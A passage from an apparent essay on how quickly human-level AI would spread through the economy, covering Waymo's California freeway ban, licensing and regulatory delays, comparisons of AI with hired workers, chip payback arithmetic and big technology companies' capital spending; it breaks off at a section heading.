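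Even after all that practice, Waymo's cars kept driving into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed work zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

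| Delay | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start of project to employees' freeway rides | 2009 to about 2024 | Capability |
| Freeway rides for employees and guests only | About 2024 to November 2025 | Waymo's own testing |
| Service at San Francisco's airport | Permit in September 2025, then a phased start | Permission |
| Freeway pause and recall | May to July 2026 | Capability |
| California freeway ban | From November 2026 | Permission, withdrawn over a fault in capability |

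The service kept running on city streets in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), the company's peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

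Like the history of steam, most of this evidence is about the period before AI reaches human level. For example, a self-driving car that recognised roadworks as well as an ordinary driver would probably not have been recalled or banned.

The ban does show one kind of delay that could continue after human-level AI arrives. Waymo's average record did not prevent the ban, because the department was judging a particular kind of error. When one person drives into a work zone, the state can punish that driver. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one may be a fault in all of them, and the state restricted the whole fleet. An accounting AI could likewise make fewer mistakes than any human accountant and still lose its permission to operate everywhere in one day. Such a loss could also be expensive. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless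 taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that airport trips are a huge part of the value Waymo could unlock, and those trips need freeways.

### Laws, licences and opponents

The law may not allow an AI to do a job it is capable of doing. In many countries, only a licensed person can sign a company's audit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices may go on sale, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards rather than lowering them to encourage adoption.

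Cowen's example is drug discovery. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for medicines, the rate of approval would limit the number of new drugs until the FDA changed how it works. A government could remove the bureaucratic part of this delay. But Narayanan points out that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Some of that time is spent observing how drugs affect people's bodies over time, and even a better regulator would have to wait for those results.

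Cowen also expects slow adoption in the parts of the economy that governments run or subsidise, which already make up a large share of GDP. To convince one AI specialist, Cowen suggested that the specialist sit in on a university faculty senate meeting. How much slow sectors would hold back total growth is a separate question. In other workplaces, employees who hate AI may resist it even if no law helps them do so.

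Professions that want to keep machines out of their work would have some public support. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an opinion piece, cites a Gallup poll in which 47% of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. People often use technologies they disapprove of, so the poll is weak evidence about adoption. It matters more for politics, because these professions will find it easier to get protective laws passed if voters already distrust AI.

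The researcher Carl Shulman gives the main reply in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He argues that the more a restriction costs, the more pressure there will be to lift it, and that a country that keeps AI out of its economy risks falling far behind its rivals. He compares this with construction, where legal limits in New York and San Francisco have pushed the price of housing to several times the cost of building it, but China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly.

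The comparison supports Shulman about the world as a whole, since some place will probably allow what others forbid, but it supports Shulman less about any one place. New York and San Francisco have kept their limits despite the enormous cost because the existing residents who benefit from them vote there. Accountants and doctors could likewise vote to keep limits on AI that benefit them. Driverless cars fit Shulman's view better. City officials in California who dislike robotaxis cannot keep them out, because the state leaves their regulation to its own agencies.

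### Who would be allowed to decide?

Even where the law allows it, people may not want to let AI make decisions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that a company might use AI in every other role but keep a human chief executive, and could then move only as fast as that person could decide.

Shulman doubts this would last. Managers are expensive and their decisions matter a great deal, so management is one of the most profitable uses for a capable AI. Companies that used AI this way would earn more, and the others would have to copy them or lose business. If the law required a human decision, a person would sign whatever the AI advisers had prepared, much as chief executives and politicians already sign work their staff prepared.

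Requiring a person to approve an AI's work might slow it down only a little. An accountant who needs two hours for a tax return completes four in an eight-hour day. If an AI prepared the returns and the accountant spent ten minutes carefully checking each one, the accountant could approve 48 a day, twelve times as many. If the accountant glanced at each for thirty seconds, the total would be 960, and the rule would hardly limit output at all.

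Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Shulman that human approval can become a formality. They think a system that needs a person to approve every action usually ends up that way or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer controls such as regular audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They also expect competition to reward caution, again citing driverless cars. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its driverless unit.

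A handful of companies is not much evidence, and Waymo also had the backing of Google's parent company. The case fits poorly with the idea that people will stay in control. Waymo was careful about where and when it drove, but it removed the human driver completely. Competition and regulation together rewarded the company that automated the job safely, and neither required a person to keep doing it.

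In their 2026 essay on software, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI became reliable enough to remove the technical reasons for human control, societies could and should still keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. A long lag would therefore be possible even with very capable AI. Their recommendation may well be right, but it is unclear whether voters and governments would accept the drawbacks.

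Shulman's argument depends on competition, and much of the economy has little. Courts and tax offices can't go bankrupt for deciding slowly, as a company can. AT&T, a regulated monopoly, took almost sixty years from its first dial exchange to replace its last operators. In sectors like these, pressure to use AI would have to come from voters, budgets or comparisons with other countries, which all work slowly. Rubber-stamping could spread faster, because a judge can start signing AI-drafted opinions without any change in the law. This would speed up the paperwork, but somebody would still have to reform the procedure, the fees and the right to appeal.

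Slow institutions can also hold back fast ones. Cowen uses the "O-ring" model, in which the weakest performer sets the productivity of the whole group, and expects that humans will soon be the weakest performers. A firm can respond by removing people from its own processes, but not from those of other institutions. For example, a company whose AI prepares its tax return in a minute would still be delayed if the tax office took four months to answer a query about it.

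### Would customers want a person?

Customers might prefer people. Shulman thinks those who claim that nobody would ever want a robot nanny are picturing today's machines. A mature robot nanny could be available day and night, have more medical knowledge than any human nanny and draw on experience with millions of children, and its care would never slip when the parents left the room.

Shulman's second point is that if incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's work costs about what you earn in an hour. Billionaires don't hire other billionaires as waiters, for example, and few parents would spend all day looking after a stranger's child so that a stranger could look after theirs, when a machine would do it better.

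This argument is persuasive about the long run if its assumptions hold. But if AI made its owners rich and left many others looking for work, incomes would be very unequal, and human service could be cheap for those who wanted it. The example also assumes excellent robots, which an AI limited to cognitive work would not provide. Parents could also cause a delay without rejecting robot nannies forever, because some would want to see how the first children turned out, which takes about twenty years. Shulman accepts that waiting to see how human brains develop would be a real limit, though not one likely to stop fast growth overall. Most spending is on things, such as accounting, where customers have less reason to care whether a human does the work.

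### If AI could do any cognitive job

An AI that could do any cognitive job would weaken most of the technical causes of delay. It would need little practice on real customers, and it could build the specialised product for each industry itself. It could also write the safety case for a regulator, who could use another copy of the AI to check it. A human manager who slowed everything down would put a firm at a disadvantage to competitors that did without one.

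The delays most likely to persist are those that more thinking cannot shorten. A five-year follow-up of patients takes five years. Legislatures have to change licensing laws, and a public body with no competitors can put off reform for as long as its funders allow. Evidence about rare disasters also takes time to collect, although it would build up quickly for a widely used system. The preference for human service would probably persist too, but in a smaller part of the economy.

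These delays could plausibly stretch adoption over decades in medicine, the courts, schools and government, but are much less likely to do so in software, marketing or ordinary bookkeeping. They also depend on political decisions, which can't be predicted by measuring AI's capabilities. For example, California let Waymo expand over the objections of local politicians, then barred it from freeways six days after three of its cars drove into a work zone.

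## Would human-level AI be installed like a machine or hired like a worker?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares human-level AI to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants, who start contributing to an economy as soon as they arrive. In a passage that *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes, he argues that human-level AI could do the same things that let these immigrants contribute so quickly. He thinks electric motors are the wrong comparison, since factory owners had to buy them, install them and learn what to do with them.

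A new machine needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. An immigrant accountant, by contrast, already knows the work and can step into a job the firm has already defined, probably within weeks, or open a practice if nobody offers a job. Byrnes expects human-level AI to be able to do both, so it could spread without trained users and even without willing employers.

*Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI more demandingly than most, as a system that can do on its own the kinds of things ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, carrying out research, learning new skills and operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot after very little practice. Byrnes complains that economists treat such an AI as capital because it isn't human, when in most other ways it is more like labour. An AI that could do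 every job in an accounting office, but only when somebody assigned the work, might still count as human-level AI, even though it could fill vacancies but would not open an office of its own.

### Helping a worker or replacing one

The essayist Gwern similarly distinguishes AI that complements workers from AI that substitutes for them. An illustrator may spend decades learning Photoshop's features, becoming slightly more productive each year, and no one can force the illustrator to go faster. A client who decides to replace the illustrator with an image generator can switch in minutes.

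Gwern wanted decorative initial letters for a website and had been asking artists about prices, expecting to pay thousands of dollars and wait months. When image generators became good enough, Gwern stopped looking for an artist that same night. Gwern later generated ten letters for a Halloween design that visitors see for a few hours a year, a job that would never have justified an artist's fee.

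Decorative letters are a very easy case, though. Gwern could see at a glance whether a letter was good, and nobody else's work depended on how it was made. AT&T took decades to replace its operators with automatic exchanges because so much else in the company depended on the operators.

### Patel's argument from low revenue

Dwarkesh Patel, who calls the diffusion lag "cope", used the comparison with hiring to explain why AI was earning so little. The argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* has five steps:

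1. Firms hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive.
2. An AI that could do the same job would be easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. A firm that liked one copy could order more and know what it was getting.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would gladly spend trillions on such an AI.
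4. AI companies' revenue is smaller than this by about four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000.
5. Today's AI therefore can't do what knowledge workers do.

The fourth step is probably exaggerated. Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of about $10 billion a year by the end of 2025. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, they earn 3,000 times as much. Revenue can also understate how much work AI does, because competition may push its price far below a human wage. At 1% of the wage, AI could do all of the world's knowledge work and bring in only $300 billion a year. That is still thirty times Anthropic's revenue, so low prices explain only part of the gap.

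People who expect slow diffusion would reject the third step. They think firms would take years to spend the money even if the AI existed, so they would also predict low revenue. Revenue figures therefore can't settle the disagreement.

Patel has better evidence in AI's failure to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed what makes people useful. A human assistant learns the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then the next small task, from experience and from colleagues. It isn't worth training a separate model for each one. If AI can't learn this way, firms have a good reason not to hire it, and we can infer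 little from their slow adoption about how they would treat an AI that could.

Patel kept this diagnosis in November 2026 but changed the forecast dramatically. In the December 2025 essay, Patel expected AGI, meaning AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two. Patel found it very implausible that automated AI researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to make AI learn on the job, as AI companies might hope. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects something close to this, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of the change came from watching AI solve famous problems in mathematics. Many results in AI research, as in mathematics, are easy to check, so AI could become very good at AI research while still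 being poor at most other jobs.

Patel still thinks that current systems lack basic learning abilities. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the example that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

If human-level AI arrived suddenly, economic change would come sooner, but the lag between the AI's arrival and that change could be longer because firms would have had little time to reorganise around weaker systems.

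### Fast, but not instant

Patel put the case against diffusion to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that AI had not reached human level but thought that diffusion was also a real source of delay. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is extremely easy to set up. Even so, individual developers and young start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does.

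At a large company, lawyers have to approve the purchase, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to give everyone access. Senior managers who know little about AI must be convinced that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain this to people two levels below them, who work out how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Old systems add to the delay, because the company may have to change its security permissions or rewrite a program that checks software before release. Claude can do the rewriting, Amodei said, but someone has to tell it to. Even customers who wanted the product so much that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process needed time.

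Some of these obstacles exist because Claude Code is a tool for developers. If an AI replaced the developers, nobody would have to train 3,000 people to use it. But senior managers would have to approve something much bigger than a software purchase, and the lawyers and security staff would still have to examine an outside supplier.

Amodei nonetheless expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, and he cites Anthropic's revenue as evidence. It grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025, then rose by another few billion in January 2026. The later figures are annual rates, not money already received. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026.

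OpenAI and Anthropic were both still growing by more than 100% a year with revenue well into the billions. Ordinary software companies slow down much sooner. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software firms with revenue above $50 million. Each time their revenue doubles, their growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half. Even if the rate falls by only a third each time, a firm growing by 300% a year at $50 million in revenue will be growing by about 14% a year at $10 billion.

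Patel and Amodei could each cite this growth as support. Anthropic's customers bought more each year, but its models also improved. Revenue would rise quickly if firms were slowly catching up with what AI could already do, and also if they immediately bought each new ability as it appeared. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on how fast sales of a model grow while the model stays the same.

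Amodei's record on programming shows the delay more directly. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, replied that the prediction was still clearly wrong, and that Amodei had expected AI coding to progress, or at least to spread, too quickly. Other companies could buy similar models, so slow diffusion must explain some of the difference between Anthropic and everyone else.

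Amodei calls AI writing 90% of lines of code a weak standard. A stronger one is AI doing 90% of a programmer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems and testing features. An even stronger one is the economy needing 90% fewer programmers. AI can therefore help programmers for some time before it replaces many of them, and a firm may never be able to say exactly when its AI changed from a tool to a worker.

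Amodei suggested that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would take one or two years to bring in trillions of dollars a year. He allowed that it could take up to five, though he doubted it would. This uncertainty is one reason Anthropic orders less computing power than its technical forecasts alone would justify. Amodei sells the product, so he has a motive to predict fast growth, but he also has a motive to blame something other than the product when growth falls short.

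### How an AI differs from a new employee

Even human immigrants don't always start work at once. Foreign doctors often have to requalify, and some employers distrust qualifications they don't recognise. AI would avoid some of these problems but have others.

One difference between hiring a person and using an AI is accountability. When a human accountant makes a serious mistake, the firm usually has to compensate the client, but the accountant may also lose a job, a licence or, in a case of fraud, their freedom. That risk gives the accountant a personal reason to be careful and the firm a reason to trust them. An AI has no career to lose. Its supplier could offer compensation instead, but it would take on the risk for every copy at once.

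Access to information is another obstacle. Patel's ideal AI employee reads all of a company's messages and files in minutes, but few companies let a new recruit see everything. An AI with only a recruit's access would lose part of its advantage, while one with full access could leak the whole archive. Before deploying the AI, a company would have to decide who may see what, which many have never done carefully because no employee could read that much.

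Some of what workers need to know is not written down. Patel suggested to Amodei that AI had advanced quickly in programming because a program's code already contains much of what a new colleague has to know. Amodei took this as a point in AI's favour, because a model can simply read code that a person might need six months to understand. Both may be right, and the speed of adoption would then depend on how much of a job people have written down.

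Patel's video editors spend months learning what Patel and the audience like. When Patel asked a language model to choose the best clips from a transcript, it did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job but could not improve with feedback, as a person would. Amodei expects a future AI to study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and to ask the staff questions. That would take much less time than a human editor needs. The AI could still learn some things only after the team published a video and saw how people reacted.

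AI workers could share such lessons with each other, but confidentiality would limit this. An accounting practice would want its own copies of the AI to pool what they knew about its clients, but not to share it with a rival's copies. General skills could therefore spread everywhere, while each firm would still have to teach its AI about its own business.

Someone also has to check the AI's work, just as managers watch new employees closely at first and less as trust grows. Using AI to check AI would be cheap, but copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 2% of tax returns. A human reviewer who catches nine out of ten of these errors leaves 0.2% of returns wrong. A second copy of the AI that misreads the tax rules in the same way, and catches only two in ten, leaves 1.6% wrong. A model from another company would catch more if it made different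 mistakes.

Firms already deal with most of these problems when they give work to an outside contractor. Contracts, limits on access and a trial period can take months to arrange, but rarely decades. So the comparison with hiring holds reasonably well for a single firm.

### From one newcomer to 100 million

One immigrant takes a vacancy that already exists, but *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* includes a joke about 100 million of them. A futurist asks an economist what would happen if that many immigrants moved to the United States, each as good as the best human experts in every field. The economist says the effect would be transformative. The immigrants also work fast and for long hours, and save nearly everything they earn. They are too clumsy for some physical jobs, but the economist points out that cognitive work earns more than half of all wages. The economist doesn't mind that their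 skin is grey and almost metallic. When the futurist asks what would happen if they were AIs, the economist predicts that bottlenecks would limit growth to 3% a year at most.

The joke exposes a real inconsistency. But an economist could also resolve it by becoming less confident about the immigrants, because existing firms don't have 100 million spare jobs, or the equipment, customers and managers to go with them.

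A standard formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Let output be

*Y* = *A* · *K*^0.4 · *L*^0.6

where *K* is capital, such as buildings and machines, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The United States has roughly 170 million workers, so 100 million more would raise *L* by 59%. If capital stayed the same, output would rise by 32%. Once capital had also grown by 59%, output would be 59% higher. Spread over ten years, that would add between four and five percentage points to annual growth, after which the boost would end. The formula treats the newcomers as average workers who all find suitable jobs immediately. As experts, they would add more, but the second assumption is the very thing in dispute.

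An economist could therefore be right that 100 million experts would transform the country and still expect the change to take a decade. AI differs from immigration because, as Byrnes points out, AI workers could help make more AI workers, which would lower their cost and create a reason to make still more. Immigrants who save all their income can use it to buy machines, but not to increase the number of immigrants.

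Cunningham (2026) goes further and thinks the economist's bottlenecks would show that human-level AI had not arrived, because if AI and human labour are interchangeable, no step in production can be waiting for a human. That argument works when the step needs a skill that AI lacks. But a step can also wait for a human because a law or a customer insists on one, even though AI could do it. Like Carl Shulman, Cunningham expects strong pressure to get around such rules, but defining AGI more strictly can't settle whether that pressure would succeed.

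### Could new firms go around the old ones?

Slow firms matter less if others can take their customers. Just as manufacturers built new plants around electric motors in the 1920s, someone could start an accounting practice with one licensed accountant to sign the returns and AI to do everything else. It would have no partners to win over, no income from hourly billing to protect and no juniors to train. Its clients would only have to change accountants, without installing or hiring any AI themselves.

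In Byrnes's scenario, AI founds these firms by itself. The law may well require a human owner or director, but one willing person per company would be enough, and high profits would attract plenty of them. Byrnes also expects competition to deal with bureaucracy. If one producer becomes bloated, others can enter the market and undercut it, unless it has a crucial patent or uses its market power to keep them out.

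New firms still need time to grow. If AI-based practices start with 1% of all accounting clients and their share doubles every year, they will have more than half within six years, or within four if it triples. Many clients stay with an accountant out of habit, which would slow this down, but established practices might copy their new rivals long before losing half their clients.

Some of the clearest 2026 evidence on how fast a company can rebuild its work around AI comes from AI companies. Patel collects several figures in the November essay on AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. The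 evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI.

Companies that own the models are the best placed to do this. They can skip procurement, much of their work already exists as code, and their staff presumably need little persuading. The models were also improving during those months, so the figures reflect new capabilities as well as new habits. The figures suggest that a willing company can change how it works within a year, even with AI below human level.

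Whether such companies can displace slower ones depends on the industry. A new accounting practice needs a licence, some software and a few clients who trust it, whereas a new hospital needs a building, equipment and, at least until robots can do the physical work, staff to do it.

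## Could investment shorten the delay, and what can money not speed up?

Human-level AI could be extraordinarily profitable for the owners of the computers it ran on, so investors would have a reason to pay to remove whatever was holding it back, such as a shortage of chips, too few power stations or an accounting firm that had not reorganised. This incentive is a large part of Carl Shulman's case for a short delay. It is a good reason to expect the money to come, but engineers and builders would still need time to turn that money into working equipment.

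### What one chip could earn

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 and, by his estimate, does about as much computation as a human brain. Suppose one H100 could do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour. It would need no sleep or holidays, so it could work all 8,760 hours of the year and do $876,000 worth of work. It would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days.

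Hardly any business offers a return like that. Owners would spend their earnings on more chips, other people would copy them, and investment in chips, power and buildings would continue until returns fell. That would happen because buyers bid up the price of chips, or because so many AI workers were for hire that their labour became cheap. If competition cut the price of the work by 90%, to $10 an hour, the chip would pay for itself in 125 days, which is still an excellent return.

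A fall in price would not weaken Shulman's argument, because returns stay high until the economy has caught up. Accountancy would cost a tenth as much only once AI accountants were plentiful, and by then much of the diffusion would already have happened.

But the calculation leaves out the server, building, cooling and power supply that a chip needs. The research group Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the full installation costs about $60,000, twice the price of the chip. Electricity adds little by comparison. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about 16 cents an hour, including cooling.

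Chips would also cost more if everyone wanted them at once. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. It normally recovers the cost of a factory over many years of sales. If it doubled its factories in one year and charged that year's customers the full cost, it would need about $170 billion in revenue instead of $70 billion. Shulman accepts that fast expansion would be wasteful in this way, but thinks buyers could easily afford it.

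The table adds these costs one at a time.

| Assumption added | Cost per installed chip | Earnings per hour, after electricity | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sells for $100 an hour | $30,000 | $100 | 12.5 days |
| Price of the work falls by 90% | $30,000 | $10 | 125 days |
| Server, building and electricity | $60,000 | $9.84 | 8 months |
| Chip has paid work half the time | $60,000 | About $4.90 | 17 months |
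| Price of the chip triples | $120,000 | About $4.90 | 34 months |

In the last row, the chip is an ordinary investment: it takes almost three years to pay for itself and may be worn out or obsolete after four to six. That row is pessimistic, because people would not pay triple the price for chips whose work sold so cheaply. If the work still sold for $100 an hour, all the other costs together would lengthen the payback to only about 100 days.

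The result depends far more on the assumption that one chip can replace one professional. If it took ten chips, every time in the table would be ten times as long. The first row would become 125 days and the last 28 years, which is too long for anyone to buy the chips. The comparison with the brain is a reason to think that one chip could eventually be enough, but the first human-level AI might need many more.

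The row for idle time accounts for the diffusion lag, because a chip earns nothing until someone uses it. If the accounting AI spent its first two years waiting for customers, insurers and regulators, the chips bought to run it would sit idle for a third to a half of their useful life. Owners would therefore try very hard to find work for their chips, but the calculation doesn't show how soon they would succeed.

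### Buying the customer

Owners with that much to gain could also pay for the reorganisation. An AI company could lend its customers engineers, as Detroit Edison did for factories in 1905, or promise to cover the losses from a wrong tax return. If customers still hesitated, an investor could buy their businesses.

Suppose an accounting practice bills $10 million a year, pays $6 million in wages and makes a profit of $2 million. An investor buys it for $10 million and gives half of the staff's work to an AI that costs a tenth of the wages it replaces. That saves $2.7 million a year and more than doubles the profit. Even if retraining, new software and severance pay cost $5 million, the savings cover that expense in less than two years.

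The people who would have to approve a reorganisation often lose by it, which is one of the most stubborn causes of delay. A takeover deals with this, because partners who sell their stakes can no longer block the change. Takeovers would not work everywhere, since many countries limit who may own an audit firm and investors cannot buy a court or a tax office. Each takeover also needs managers who know how to carry out the change, although a human-level AI could do much of their work.

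Most of this kind of preparation is recorded as wages, so capital spending figures tell us little about whether firms are doing it. They mainly measure how fast companies are building the supply of AI.

### What the technology companies are spending

Investment by large technology companies is growing very fast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. In June, the forecast for 2026 was $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

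Later figures are in line with this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and still more in 2027. Forecasters have kept underestimating this spending. Wall Street analysts surveyed earlier expected the largest AI builders to spend $527 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs.

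The forecast of $755 billion equals 2.4% of American GDP, while telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison somewhat overstates AI investment, because the five companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts computing infrastructure alone at 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

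The companies paid for most of this out of their profits at first, but they no longer can. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by about 23%, so Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in. The five largest builders issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

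Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". Factory owners in 1900, by contrast, kept their steam engines and shafts until they wore out. They could wait because most of their rivals had old plants too, whereas Amazon's rivals are building now.

The spending will pay off only if customers use far more AI. Mint reported that big technology firms were expected to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, and that JPMorgan Chase estimated they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make this worthwhile. AI revenue was about $50 billion at the time. Human-level AI could easily bring in $650 billion, which is only about 2% of knowledge workers' pay if they are paid $30 trillion a year. The danger for investors is a long period in which AI is good enough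 to attract their money, but firms adopt it too slowly, or it is still too limited, to earn that money back.

### What the spending implies about expectations

A company that builds more data centres than it can profit from is wasting its money. Wachter and Wachter assume that the five companies are not making this mistake, and infer the companies' beliefs from their spending. They calculate how much more productive the AI business must have become to justify the equipment.

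In their model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. They treat the $155 billion spent in 2022 as just enough to replace the quarter of the equipment that wears out each year, which implies a stock of $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. If productivity has risen by a factor *m*, that money must cover the larger stock and four years of wear:

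2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*]

This gives *m* ≈ 2.7. Almost half of the money is estimated spending for 2027, for which no company has issued formal guidance. The same calculation for 2024 to 2026 gives about 2.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of this size in 2029 and a 50% chance of one in 2030. If neither happens, AI adds 5 percentage points to GDP in total by 2030. If both happen, it adds 58 points and makes up 39% of the economy. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty and did not derive it from investment data, so the spending supports only the first jump.

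The companies could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point out that telecommunications firms laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and that when companies race for the same market, each may build as if it will win. To allow for such a race, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump in productivity still ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

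This model mostly leaves out customers. Output rises as soon as AI becomes more productive, and again once the companies have installed more equipment, without anyone having to change a licensing law or redesign an office. The investment data therefore show that large companies expect AI to earn a great deal fairly soon, but we can't use the model to judge whether their customers will be ready.

Overconfident investors might still shorten the lag. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy that can settle with either a little AI equipment or a lot. When there is a lot, AI does many of the tasks workers used to do, and more income goes to the owners of capital. They save more as they grow richer, which lowers interest rates and makes the larger stock of equipment worth keeping.

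In this model, an economy that starts with little equipment never reaches the richer condition if investors are sensible, because at realistic prices building enough equipment isn't profitable. A period of excessive optimism can get it there. High share prices encourage companies to build, and if enough equipment exists by the time investors notice their mistake, share prices fall but the equipment and higher wages remain. If investors notice too early, building stops and the economy slides back.

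Caballero's paper opens with John Maynard Keynes's judgement that the construction of 1925 to 1929 enriched the world enormously, even though some of the investment was foolish. American factories were installing electric motors during the same boom. But the paper describes a possibility without giving it a date or probability. Its model also limits how much AI the economy can deploy, to represent constraints such as power, data and organisations' ability to absorb AI. Investment can increase deployment up to that limit but cannot raise the limit itself.

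AI equipment also ages much faster than a railway or a factory building. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the boom collapsed a year before human-level AI arrived, most of the chips would still be useful. After a six-year gap, the buildings and power connections would remain, but few of the chips would.

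### The cost of being a year early

An uncertain lag is also a reason not to invest. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports how Amodei illustrated the problem with Anthropic's numbers. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from about $10 billion to $1 trillion in two years. Since a data centre takes one or two years to build and reserve, Anthropic would have to order the computing power long before it knew whether the revenue was coming.

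Suppose the company committed to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year. If its revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion. If the second tenfold rise came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei said even $800 billion in revenue would leave the company bankrupt, with no way to insure against it.

Amodei's doubts are about when the revenue would arrive, not about the technology. His example was the COVID-19 vaccines, which took about a year and a half to reach most people after the first ones were developed.

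Buying too few chips also causes problems. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A forecast of slow diffusion can therefore help cause it, because a company that expects slow sales will order fewer chips and then have none to spare when customers come.

A wrong forecast is less dangerous for a company that can afford to wait. If chips last four years and the customers arrive a year late, Amazon loses about a quarter of the chips' useful life. It can cover that loss from its other businesses and rent the chips to someone else in the meantime. An AI laboratory that borrowed the full price of its chips may not survive the delay. This is one reason for laboratories to rent so much of their computing power from larger companies.

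Financing has mostly been available so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power at the leading laboratories. But The Information, introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, said that capital had become the main bottleneck. Those companies are much smaller than Amazon or Google and depend more on lenders, so both accounts may be right about the companies they describe.

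Even the largest companies could not keep increasing their spending at the present rate for long without new revenue. If spending doubled every year after 2027, it would reach about $8.7 trillion in 2030. That is more than the roughly $5.7 trillion that Wachter and Wachter expect for all private investment in the United States, including houses, in 2027. Eventually, revenue from AI would have to fund further investment, and that revenue depends on how quickly people adopt AI.

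### How fast chips and data centres can multiply

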